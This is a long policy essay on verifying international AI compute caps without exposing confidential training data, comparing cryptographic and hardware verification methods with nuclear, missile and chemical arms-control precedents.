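Compute figures and training records don't show how a model behaves, which only testing can establish. A log may show that the operator ran a test and how the model scored, but not whether the test was hard enough or whether the testers tried seriously to get dangerous answers out of the model.

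The training record does, however, contain what someone would need to test the model for safety. Baker and colleagues observe that much of the verification problem is the same for any rule, because the verifier has to identify the models, data and code that the operator used to run the agreed tests on them. A system that checks a compute cap by repeating parts of the training run would therefore already hold a checkpoint that someone could test for safety.

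Even a thorough test of the checkpoint would not cover the safeguards around the finished product, which may include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of suspicious accounts and limits on who can use the model. Operators usually add these after training and can change them at any time. A company might run a model with dangerous knowledge fairly safely behind good filters. If it publishes the model, as DeepSeek did with V4, anyone can run a copy without the filters, but the training records could be identical in both cases.

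### Do rivals already know most of this?

Daley worries that a rival could use compliance data to learn how a state organises its AI effort. Developers also treat technical details as valuable. Fist, Khan and colleagues note in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture, training method and data in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. Leading companies now publish very little such detail. They have some reason to withhold it, since Mertens and colleagues found that the most efficient developers of small models needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same performance.

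Fist and colleagues nevertheless want companies to publish more, and consider the commercial and geopolitical risks manageable. They think most or all leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry's general technical trends, so publishing them is unlikely to change the balance between the two countries. They make an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs, particularly ones that foreign companies don't know about. *DeepSeek-V4* is some evidence for their view, because a leading Chinese developer chose to publish its models' sizes, the amount of training data and an outline of its methods.

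Their argument is about trends across the industry, though, and verifying a treaty would require information about particular companies and training runs. The same recommendations call for American intelligence agencies to devote more resources to Chinese laboratories' executives, research leaders and computer systems, which would make little sense if nothing important were left to learn. DeepSeek's openness is also weak evidence about what a government would accept, because DeepSeek chose what to publish and when.

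It is most reasonable to treat compute totals as common knowledge for released models, because outsiders can often estimate the total to within a factor of ten and test the model themselves. The argument is much weaker for unreleased and military models. It doesn't apply to training records, because Epoch AI's methods can't recover a company's data, reward models or checkpoints. Negotiators could reasonably ask for totals, perhaps rounded, and still treat anything more detailed as secret.

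| Record | Use in checking compliance | What it could disclose to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Checks a cap on chips and limits how much training is possible | Where the chips are, how fast capacity is growing and the largest model a state could train |
| Power readings for a whole site | Show roughly when the chips were busy | How heavily the operator uses the site |
| Detailed measurements of single chips | Help distinguish training from other work | Possibly the model's architecture |
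| Total compute of one run | Checks a cap on training, if the total is accurate | A wide range of possible sizes and, for a public model, how efficient the training method is |
| Parameters and training tokens | Let the verifier recalculate the total | How large the model is, roughly what it costs to run and how much data the operator has |
| Declarations over several years | Show whether each declared run stayed under the cap | The operator's pace and, if they include applications or small runs, its plans |
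| Usage log | Supports compute accounting | How the operator divides its chips between research, training and customers |
| Full training record | Checks the total by repeating part of the run, and can check many other rules about training | The training method and data, many of the developer's safety practices, and the model itself |

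## Can compliance be checked without handing over the records?

A verifier can check whether a run stayed under 10²⁴ FLOP without reading the training record itself, if a process it trusts reads the record, does the arithmetic and reports the result. The process takes in terabytes of data and releases only an agreed answer. If that answer is "pass", the verifier learns only that the total was below the cap.

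Ideally, an operator could keep its computations completely private and still prove that they followed the rules. Harack, Trager and colleagues, a group led from the University of Oxford, call this verifiable confidential computing in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025). They accept that real systems will only approximate it. Designers can use four main techniques, which differ mostly in what the two sides have to trust.

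| Technique | What goes in | What the verifier gets | What both sides have to trust | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments with random challenges | A fingerprint of every record, then the few records the verifier picks | Whether those records match their fingerprints | The hash function and the device that took the fingerprints | Standard software, but secure devices for data centres are unfinished |
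| Trusted cluster | Records, fingerprints and test code | An agreed answer | The computers and the guards around them | Designs and early engineering |
| Confidential computing | Encrypted records or models, and test code | An agreed answer | The company that made the chip | On sale, with small pilots |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nothing, because the records stay with the operator | A proof that a stated claim is true | Mathematics | Works for spot checks, far too slow for whole training runs |

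### Commitments and random challenges

As in Shavit's scheme, the operator commits to a record by sending the verifier a hash of it. The hash hides a long record well, but a verifier could guess a short one. If the operator committed only to a compute total, the verifier could hash every plausible total until one matched. The operator can prevent this by appending a long random number to the record before hashing it.

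The verifier picks records at random only after receiving the hashes, so the operator can't know which records it could safely falsify. A computer then hashes the chosen records again to confirm that they haven't changed.

A verifier needs to check only a fairly small sample of the records. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calculates that if 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.1 per cent of all records are false, however many records there are. Whether that is good enough depends on the cap. For an operator with 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, 0.1 per cent of a year's computing is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is enough to break the MIRI cap of 10²⁴. Ruling out 10²⁴ FLOP of hidden computing with the same confidence would take about 3,800 checks, if each record covered the same amount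 of computing.

A commitment can't show that the original record was true, so designers want to take the hashes from the chips, as Shavit does, or from the network cables while the work is happening.

The operator must also keep the records themselves until the verifier can no longer ask for them. These records may include patients' medical details or classified intelligence, and some AI companies promise certain customers that they will store nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk. Large customers could store their own data and produce it on request, and small customers could be exempt. The operator could delete records after a few days if no discrepancy had appeared, or the verifier could pick a random sample of hashes and let the operator delete every record outside the sample. Storage costs around 0.01 per cent as much as running the model.

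Early deletion, though, prevents verifiers from checking the records again later. *A system overview* says verifiers should be able to re-examine old records with better software, so that a cheat has to fool future tests as well as present ones.

### Trusted clusters

Someone has to open the chosen records to check them. The verifier could copy the records if the check ran on its computers, and the operator could fake the result if the check ran on its own. The trusted cluster that Shavit uses for replay avoids both problems because the two sides guard it together and disconnect it from outside networks. It can run any test code that both sides have approved, and it erases its memory after releasing the result.

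The difficulty is finding computers that both sides trust. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites researchers who hid a backdoor in a chip by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon. The backdoor adds no components, and even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it. The draft concludes that rival states should each bring their own computers and release an answer only if all the computers produce the same one, rather than keep looking for a complex chip that both can trust.

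### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data from whoever owns the machine processing it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone verify the chip's digital signature. The chip sets aside a protected area, called a secure enclave, and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. It also hashes the software running there and signs the hash, which is called attestation. Each party compares the signed hash with the hash of the software it approved, and sends its data only if they match. When the enclave finishes, it releases the result and shuts down.

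Confidential computing slows the chip by less than 5 per cent. The protection fails if the chip's secrets leak, or if the manufacturer conspires with the company that runs the machine. Both are hard to rule out in an agreement between the United States and China. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American, so a Chinese laboratory using their chips would have to trust that none of them would help the US government. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks that confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but that it would be foolhardy to rely on it against a serious attack by either country.

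The first pilot involved partners on good terms. In 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested whether the institute could evaluate a model without either side seeing the other's material. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, each side first published a mock version of its material so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the original. Both sides then reviewed and signed the code, and an enclave on an H100 received the model and the questions, ran the test and sent the result to the researcher.

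The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run. Neither side put a real secret at risk, because the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test used five rows from a public biology dataset. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture. Harack cites this pilot as evidence that the approach could work at scale today, but the pilot doesn't support a claim that strong.

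A later pilot used real secrets. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing the model and without Google seeing their questions. The evaluators were AVERI, a research institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.

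This is much better evidence that confidential testing can work, but *Double Blind Evals* also describes weaknesses that would matter a great deal between rivals. AVERI could not inspect some of Google's code because it was proprietary. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud service, and provided the service that signed and checked the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, but a rival state probably wouldn't accept it. The AVERI test also used a single H100, but the largest models need many chips working together. According to the account of the 2024 pilot, the timing of messages between those chips could reveal proprietary information.

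### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator run the check on its own computers and still convince the verifier. The operator commits to its data, and the two sides write the check as a very long list of equations. The operator shows that it has numbers satisfying every equation, without revealing the numbers. The verifier tests this with random challenges, which a cheating operator has almost no chance of answering correctly. One standard method reduces checking a sum of a billion terms to 30 short rounds of challenge and reply, which helps because most of a neural network's computation consists of long sums.

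An operator could commit to a model's parameters N and training tokens D and prove that 6ND is below 10²⁴ with very little computing. That would show only that the committed numbers satisfy the formula, not that they describe a real training run. Proving that they do would take much more computing, because the proof would have to cover the calculations inside the model.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), by the team behind ReplayAudit, collects the current costs shown in the table. The figures are for different systems and levels of security, so they are only roughly comparable.

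| What the operator proves | Model size (parameters) | Proving speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds | One A100 |
| Generating text | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | One H100 |
| One step of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds | One A100 |
| Most of a test of a finished model on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds | One A100 |

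The verifier usually does far less work than the operator, often taking only milliseconds or seconds. Proving a step of fine-tuning takes the operator about 1,000 times as long as running it. At that ratio, an operator that needed a month to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 H100s would need about 80 years to prove the whole run on the same chips. Proving one step in every thousand would still double the computing. Full training is probably even harder to prove, because the fine-tuning in these tests changed only a small set of added parameters.

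Spot checks of inference are much more practical. *A system overview* estimates that, for a fleet of 200,000 chips answering 17 billion requests a day, 100 extra chips could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules. The text-generation figure in the table, from the company Attestable, works out at about 20 times as fast per token as the forward pass used in this estimate, so the checks may already need fewer chips.

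Two technical problems remain. Standard proofs hide a model's parameters but reveal its architecture, from which a rival could work out N. Proof systems also use exact whole-number arithmetic, while ordinary training rounds its results, so a proof that matched the original run exactly would have to reproduce every rounding step, which nobody has yet done for a large model.

Some methods take less computation but prove less. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the operator commits to all the intermediate values in a model's calculation and reveals only those along a few random paths. This cuts the proving time from minutes to milliseconds and can catch an operator that substitutes a very different model. But the verifier sees the revealed values, so the method isn't zero-knowledge. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo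 and colleagues, 2026), whose results are in the table's last row, the operator commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the operator proves how well the model scores on them. The proof doesn't cover the training, so it takes the same computation however long training took, but it can't show whether the run broke a compute cap.

### Following one question through the system

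*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* combines commitments with a form of trusted cluster, and keeps zero-knowledge proofs in reserve until they become cheaper. One question it could answer is whether a group of chips was really serving customers with an approved model, as the operator declared. This would help with compute accounting, where customer work is hard to tell apart from some kinds of training. The check would go like this:

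1. A customer's request travels to the chips along a cable with a network tap. The tap copies the passing data and hashes it in batches. It can't interpret the data or run new software, which leaves very little for a hacker to attack.
2. The hashes leave along an optical fibre that splits in two, so the operator and the verifier receive the same signal. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else. It also retransmits the signal with its own equipment, to remove any message hidden in the timing or the light.
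3. The operator stores the traffic and keeps a list of what each batch contains.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link into a sealed room at the data centre.
5. The operator loads the matching traffic, the model, and details such as the software versions and the number of requests that the chips processed together.
6. The room contains at least three separate computer systems. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each confirms the hashes, reconstructs the request and runs the model again.
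7. Each system compares its result with the recorded one and checks whether the model is on the approved list. If all three agree, the answer goes to both sides. When nothing is wrong, it contains only the hashes they checked.

Running a large model takes fast AI chips, which both sides may distrust. In step 6, each system can therefore pass the heavy computation to an untrusted chip but withhold the result that the operator recorded, so that a compromised chip can't copy it.

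The operator fails the check if it can't produce data that match a hash. If the repeated calculation gives a different result, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so an investigation follows. If the three systems disagree with each other, no answer leaves the room and an investigation also follows.

The author hopes that the equipment will cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Most of the parts exist, but nobody has built the filter for hidden signals in the unprogrammable form that a treaty would probably need. Training is harder to monitor than inference because the chips exchange far more data, so the author suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for monitoring training are ready. Under a cap on training compute, the system would therefore be most useful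 at first for confirming which chips were not training.

### The Oxford alternative

The Oxford proposal has the same basic structure. Hardware in the operator's data centre produces commitments, and the verifier later tests the underlying data somewhere secure. The commitments could come from the confidential computing features of existing chips or from new devices in the network. Harack and colleagues prefer devices with a narrow purpose because they don't need the most advanced manufacturing. The two countries could make them together in an older type of factory, or test them thoroughly afterwards. With a concentrated effort, this might take as little as several months, but the group expects a full system for regulating data centres to take a few years.

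The two schemes differ most in where the data go. In the Oxford scheme, the operator sends them to a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. In *A system overview*, confidential data never leave the operator's building, even in encrypted form.

A single neutral site is easier to guard than a sealed room in every data centre, and the parties have to agree on its design only once. But it would hold the secrets of several countries in one place, which would make it a very attractive target. A government would probably find it easier to keep military work in its own building, even if it had to let in the verifier's computers. The Oxford scheme also needs hardware that both sides trust, and nobody has shown how two rivals could certify a complex chip together. The later design seems better in this respect because each side has to trust only its own hardware.

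### What the answers give away

Even a perfectly sealed system reveals whatever its answers contain. A pass or fail result at one fixed threshold reveals at most one bit of information, which is fairly harmless, but a verifier that can choose each question after seeing the previous answer learns much more.

Suppose the verifier knows only that a run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ FLOP, and the true figure is 2 × 10²⁵. Each question can cut the remaining range in half on a logarithmic scale:

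| Question | Answer | Remaining range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Was it above 10²⁶? | No | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ |
| Was it above 10²⁵? | Yes | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ |
| Was it above 3.2 × 10²⁵? | No | 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Was it above 1.8 × 10²⁵? | Yes | 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Six more questions of the same kind | | 1.999 × 10²⁵ to 2.017 × 10²⁵ |

The original range covers four powers of ten, so after n questions the top of the remaining range is 10^(4 ÷ 2ⁿ) times the bottom. After ten questions this ratio is 1.009, so the verifier knows the total to within about 1 per cent, which is practically as much as the operator would reveal by declaring it. Another ten questions could reveal N almost as precisely, and the verifier could then calculate D from C ≈ 6ND.

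Ten evenly spaced thresholds, fixed in advance, would have divided the range into only 11 parts, each with a top 10^(4 ÷ 11), or about 2.3, times its bottom. An agreement should therefore fix the questions before the run begins and limit their number. One threshold is enough for a simple cap. The MIRI draft needs two, one for approval and one for the ban.

The limit on questions has to apply to each run for as long as the records exist. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor inside an enclave answers a limited number of questions about private files in each session. Each answer is true, false, unsure or error, so it can carry up to two bits. But a verifier that can open new sessions at will can ask unlimited questions. The same problem arises if the parties lower the compute cap every year and retest old runs against each new cap.

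Limiting the number of questions a verifier can ask protects small facts, such as N or the length of a run. Large secrets are fairly safe even without a limit if the answers are only yes or no. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so a verifier that received a million one-bit answers a day would need about 22,000 years to extract it.

A verifier could also use secret tests to ask extra questions. Harack points out that a verifier may need to hide its tests, because an operator that knew them could train a model to pass. Some tests also contain dangerous knowledge, for example about biological weapons. In *Double Blind Evals*, each side can hide parts of its code as long as those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out of the enclave. But the agreed result still leaves the enclave, so a hidden test could reveal whether a model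 has more than 400 billion parameters by returning "fail" if it does. Harack and colleagues suggest "meta-evaluations" to check that a secret test does what its owner claims, but concede that these may never be perfect. A compute cap avoids the problem because the code that adds up operations can be public.

Deliberate faults can also carry information. In the design with three computer systems, the verifier's own system sees the operator's data and could give a wrong result on purpose. The systems would then disagree, and the lack of an answer would be a signal to the verifier. *A system overview* counts this as one bit per fault and proposes that the parties agree on how many faults they will tolerate. That number may have to be very small, because if the verifier's system could choose which of 1,024 checks to spoil, its choice would convey ten bits. Releasing results in large batches would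 help, because the verifier would no longer see which check had failed.

### When the answer is unclear

A check can also fail for innocent reasons, such as a software update that someone forgot to record. If one check in 10,000 failed this way and the verifier made a million checks a day, it would have 100 false alarms a day. Treating each of them as cheating would destroy the agreement, but ignoring them would let real cheating go unnoticed. One reader of *A system overview* raised this objection to its plan to use AI agents to judge what a model was being used for. An operator could keep the alarms caused by its cheating within the normal rate of false alarms until the verifier learned to dismiss them.

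Hardware faults alone shouldn't cause many alarms. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most 30 random memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation, or about 26 a year across 100,000 devices, so an operator that blamed cosmic rays every week for failures in a small random sample would not be very convincing. Checks that involve judgement, such as whether a customer was planning fraud, would produce many more doubtful results than checks of a compute total.

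Baker and colleagues set out what a verifier could do about an ambiguous finding, from the mildest response to the most severe:

1. It asks the operator for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
2. It investigates the suspicious site or activity more closely, with larger samples and more interviews.
3. It asks for more intrusive checks. The tests could release more information, or more people could examine the operator's declarations. The operator's own employees would come first, and in the end the verifier might read the code itself.
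4. It demands that the operator switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation.
5. The parties that enforce the agreement impose part of a penalty, so that an operator can't get away with a series of small, ambiguous violations.

The third step removes much of the protection. Baker and colleagues note that copying a model would take terabytes, far more than one bit, but that a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or some of the training data. A verifier that wanted those secrets would therefore benefit from ambiguous results, and could cause them by designing tests that honest operators sometimes fail.

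Escalation needs the same limits as the original questions. The parties could agree in advance which results justify a further question, what that question may be and how much the answer may reveal. They could also let the operator choose to pause instead of undergoing a more intrusive check. A pause can be extremely expensive, but it reveals almost nothing about the model. However, it would not show whether a past run broke the cap, so the operator might eventually have to choose between disclosing more and accepting a penalty.

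### From compliance questions to safety questions

The sealed room in *A system overview* is designed to run any program, because the rules may change and cheats will invent new tricks. Harack considers this kind of flexibility a benefit, since a company could use one system to prove that it was following its own standards, national law and an international agreement. But people can also use a system that flexible to investigate safety, not just compliance.

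In Liang and colleagues' method, the auditor can measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests instead of how well it predicts text, and the rest of the proof stays the same. The enclaves in the Gemini pilot were already running safety tests.

The parties could build a machine that only compares a total with a threshold. It could not be used to assess safety, but it would have no way to verify the total. Verifying the total by replaying training requires a checkpoint, and the computer that runs the replay could also test that checkpoint for safety.

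*A system overview* describes computers that can block any program unless both sides have signed it, so an operator could prevent a safety test by refusing to sign. The hardware would enforce that refusal, but it couldn't protect the operator from pressure to sign. That pressure would be greatest when an ambiguous result had already put the operator under suspicion.

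## How have arms-control and nuclear agreements restricted the use of verification data?

A machine can limit what information leaves a sealed room, but governments must still agree on what may leave and what the recipient may do with it. They have faced the same problem for decades when inspecting missile factories, nuclear plants and chemical works, and have dealt with it mostly through written rules. The strictest rules impose purpose limitation, which means nobody may use or share information except for the purpose for which inspectors collected it.

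### The transparency-security trade-off

Arms-control agreements are rare, even though arms races are expensive for both sides. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a state could remove its rival's fear of cheating by letting the rival inspect everything, but that this would also show the rival how to win a war. They conclude that fear of cheating can't fully explain why agreements are rare.

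They make the argument with a model in which one state may secretly build new weapons and the other watches it. In a deal, the watching state offers better terms on whatever the two are disputing, and the other agrees not to arm. Leaving out a discount for delay, the second state keeps its word if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects a round that hasn't succeeded. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most the watcher can offer as a reward. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapons than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheat stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. (In the model, successful arming also becomes known.)

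If G is five times S, each round has a 10 per cent chance of success, and the cost is negligible, the chance of detection has to be at least 44 per cent. If spies and satellites provide only 20 per cent, inspections have to make up the difference. But inspections may also reveal weak points in the inspected country's defences, and if they reveal enough, the watching state will do better by breaking the deal and exploiting them. No deal is possible when every level of inspection is either too weak to reassure one side or too revealing for the other to accept.

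Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security, and his palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work. Thorough inspections would therefore have helped anyone planning a coup, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction to mean that Iraq had something to hide, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

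Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could count them. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspections, partly because it didn't want France to find out that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low.

Better inspection methods can reduce the amount of secret information that verification exposes. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. In the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to much narrower access. American negotiators devised a sensor to show whether missiles leaving a Soviet factory were of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

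Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the arming the trade-off caused. Other scholars have put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a deal only because the trade-off rules out inspections intrusive enough to satisfy them. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make agreements possible.

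In principle, a neutral monitor removes the trade-off, because it can see everything and report only whether a state is complying. Both sides then have to trust that the monitor will report cheating and that the other side has not infiltrated it, and Iraq had good reason to doubt the second. Four agreements since the 1960s have handled the information in quite different ways:

| Agreement | What it collects | Who receives it | What else it can reveal | Main limit |
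|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Amounts of nuclear material and designs of plants | The IAEA | Commercial processes and plant layouts | Only for verification |
| START and New START | Recordings of missile test flights | The rival government | How well the missiles work | Under New START, only a few flights a year |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declarations of chemical production and inspection findings | An international organisation, and other members in part | Production plans and manufacturing methods | Only for those who need to know |
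| Nuclear test-ban treaty | Vibrations, sounds and traces of radioactivity | All member states | Earthquakes, tsunamis and reactor accidents | Few limits, with some second uses agreed openly |

### Nuclear safeguards and nuclear safety

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA (2025) counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in mid-2025. Most of these agreements follow the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, usually called INFCIRC/153.

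The central method is bookkeeping. For each part of a plant, the Agency works out

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a fuel plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of uranium, receives 1,000, ships 950 and finds 248 at the end, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. Under INFCIRC/153, the Agency's technical conclusion is a statement of that amount and its margin of error. The Agency must then judge whether measurement error could explain the gap or whether someone may have taken the material.

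To set up the accounts, the IAEA needs design information about each plant, including its capacity, its layout and the route nuclear material takes through it. INFCIRC/153 lists six purposes for this information, all concerning verification, such as choosing where to measure the material and how to check the records. The Agency may ask only for the minimum it needs. A state can also request a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out.

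A state can also require the IAEA to examine its most sensitive designs on the state's premises. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) says these documents normally stay at the plant under an IAEA seal. For designs that leave the plant, the UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, uses a form called the *Research and Power Reactors Design Information Questionnaire* (2026). It is marked "highly confidential" on every page, with an instruction to hand it over only to someone who signs for it.

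Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 bars the International Atomic Energy Agency from passing safeguards information to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions. The Agency may give specific information to its Board of Governors, and to staff who need it for their "official duties in connection with safeguards", but only as far as the work requires. It may also publish summaries of the material under safeguards if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

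The IAEA also has a department for nuclear safety, whose staff INFCIRC/153 does not mention. On a plain reading, an engineer who works only on reactor safety may not see the files, because they have no duties in connection with safeguards. But the rule depends on a person's duties rather than their department, so a safety engineer assigned to help with a safeguards inspection could presumably see whatever that task required. A government is also always free to send the same drawings to the safety department itself. The IAEA's older safeguards rules, from the 1960s, use almost the same wording as INFCIRC/153.

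One drawback of this separation is that paragraph 5, read strictly, would prevent an inspector who noticed a cracked pipe from mentioning it to colleagues in the safety department. Inspectors must still follow the plant's health and safety procedures, and they may not operate the plant or do anything that affects its safety.

The IAEA's 1956 Statute allowed the Agency to examine reactor designs in projects it supported, both for possible military use and for compliance with health and safety standards. But INFCIRC/153, which the Board approved in 1971, confines safeguards to the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that states do not divert material to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives.

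Reactor safety falls under a different system, in which national regulators license and inspect reactors and the IAEA publishes safety standards. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which came into force in 1996, governments report on the safety of their nuclear power plants and review each other's reports at regular meetings. If a government marks information as protected, the others may use it only for the purpose for which they received it. The debates at the review meetings are confidential.

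The two systems protect information in both directions, but the safety system is a much weaker check. Carleton University (2012) described a report in which its researcher Trevor Findlay found gaps in the IAEA's powers after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The safety plan that followed only encouraged states to submit their reactors to peer review. Carlson (2011), in *After Fukishima*, argued that because accidents can affect other countries, nuclear activities should not be the exclusive business of individual states. Confidential safeguards made it easier for states to accept inspectors, but they did not open reactor safety to inspection.

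Within countries, the same regulator often handles both safety and safeguards. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is responsible for safety, security and safeguards, as Sugden notes. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates reactor safety and also collects its *Design Information Questionnaire*, headed with the name of the IAEA's Department of Safeguards, from plants that the US has made eligible for inspection. A government has little to fear from combining the two roles because it already has access to its own plants, but the restriction matters for information that goes abroad.

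Safety and safeguards also overlap in plant engineering. Whitlock (2024) recommends designing plants with safeguards in mind from the start, partly because this makes it easier for operators to share the data they use to run the plant. *Overview of Safety, Security and Safeguards considerations for Novel Advanced Reactors* (Poghosyan, 2022) reports that staff in the IAEA's safety department have been studying where safety and safeguards conflict or help each other in new kinds of reactor. They can do this by comparing the requirements, without opening any country's safeguards files.

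### Whether the nuclear rules hold

A state that believes the Agency has broken its agreement can take most disputes to a three-member tribunal for a binding decision, but leaks are hard to prove. Iran complained in 2005 that the Agency was not doing enough to protect confidential information, particularly in its reports to the Board, and was still complaining 15 years later. Reporting to the Board clearly puts confidentiality at risk because its members are governments, so anything the Agency tells it to justify an accusation also reaches the accused state's rivals.

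Outsiders have trouble judging how well the Agency handles information. The National Security Archive's *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* reports that in 1996 the Board adopted a more liberal policy for releasing documents but never published the policy. An agency can protect its members' secrets and still publish its rules for doing so. An AI verifier would have much less reason to keep those rules private, since both sides would want to check them.

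Nuclear safeguards are also an incomplete precedent for the United States and China, because the strictest safeguards apply to countries without nuclear weapons. According to the IAEA's glossary, the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers, including these two, to accept safeguards. They have volunteered some or all of their civilian plants and material, and the IAEA chooses what to inspect from that list.

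Even those countries can withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty permits. The state must tell the Agency how much it has withdrawn and confirm that none of it will go into a nuclear weapon, but under INFCIRC/153 the Agency does not need classified knowledge of the military activity. A similar exemption in an AI agreement would protect military models, but the verifier would be unable to tell whether one of them had broken a cap.

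### Missile telemetry

Under START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, each side gave sensitive data directly to the other. During a test flight, a missile radios telemetry, which is measurements such as its acceleration, back to its designers. An outsider who receives these measurements can estimate how much weight the missile can carry and how many warheads it releases, both of which mattered for START's limits. The same measurements help show how well the missile works, which is why its designers collect them.

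An earlier treaty, SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, allowed each side to encrypt telemetry unless doing so impeded verification. The two sides then argued for years about which measurements verification required. When Moscow asked Washington to name the ones it needed, American officials declined because the answer would have revealed what US intelligence could intercept. A verifier of an AI agreement could face the same problem if it had to explain which parts of a training record would reveal a violation.

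START replaced this with a nearly complete exchange of flight-test data. It banned encryption and jamming on test flights, with some exceptions, and required each side to hand over its recordings afterwards. The treaty restricted what the two governments could release to the public, especially the coordinates and diagrams of missile sites, but each government's analysts could still use the recordings to judge how good the missiles were. Both governments accepted that the data would serve this purpose as well as verification, and each received the same kind of data from the other.

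New START, which followed in 2011, did not limit how much missiles could carry, and inspectors could directly check the number of warheads on deployed missiles. Verification therefore depended much less on telemetry. The two sides still exchanged recordings from an equal number of launches, up to five a year, and each side chose which of its own launches to share. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

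Once verification no longer depended on missile data, the negotiators protected the data mainly by sharing less of it. This probably worked better than a promise not to analyse the recordings would have, because each government could count the recordings it handed over but could not see what the other's intelligence analysts did with them.

### Chemical plants

A chemical plant may hold valuable commercial secrets and use some of the same substances as a weapons factory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires governments to declare plants that make or use listed chemicals above certain amounts. For many of these plants, governments must also declare the operator's expected activities for the following year. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can then visit. Together, the declarations and visits could reveal a company's production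 plans and manufacturing methods. Some inspections also take place at military sites.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex is considerably more detailed than paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153. The OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs. A government can mark any information it supplies as confidential, and within the OPCW only people who need the information may see it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave.

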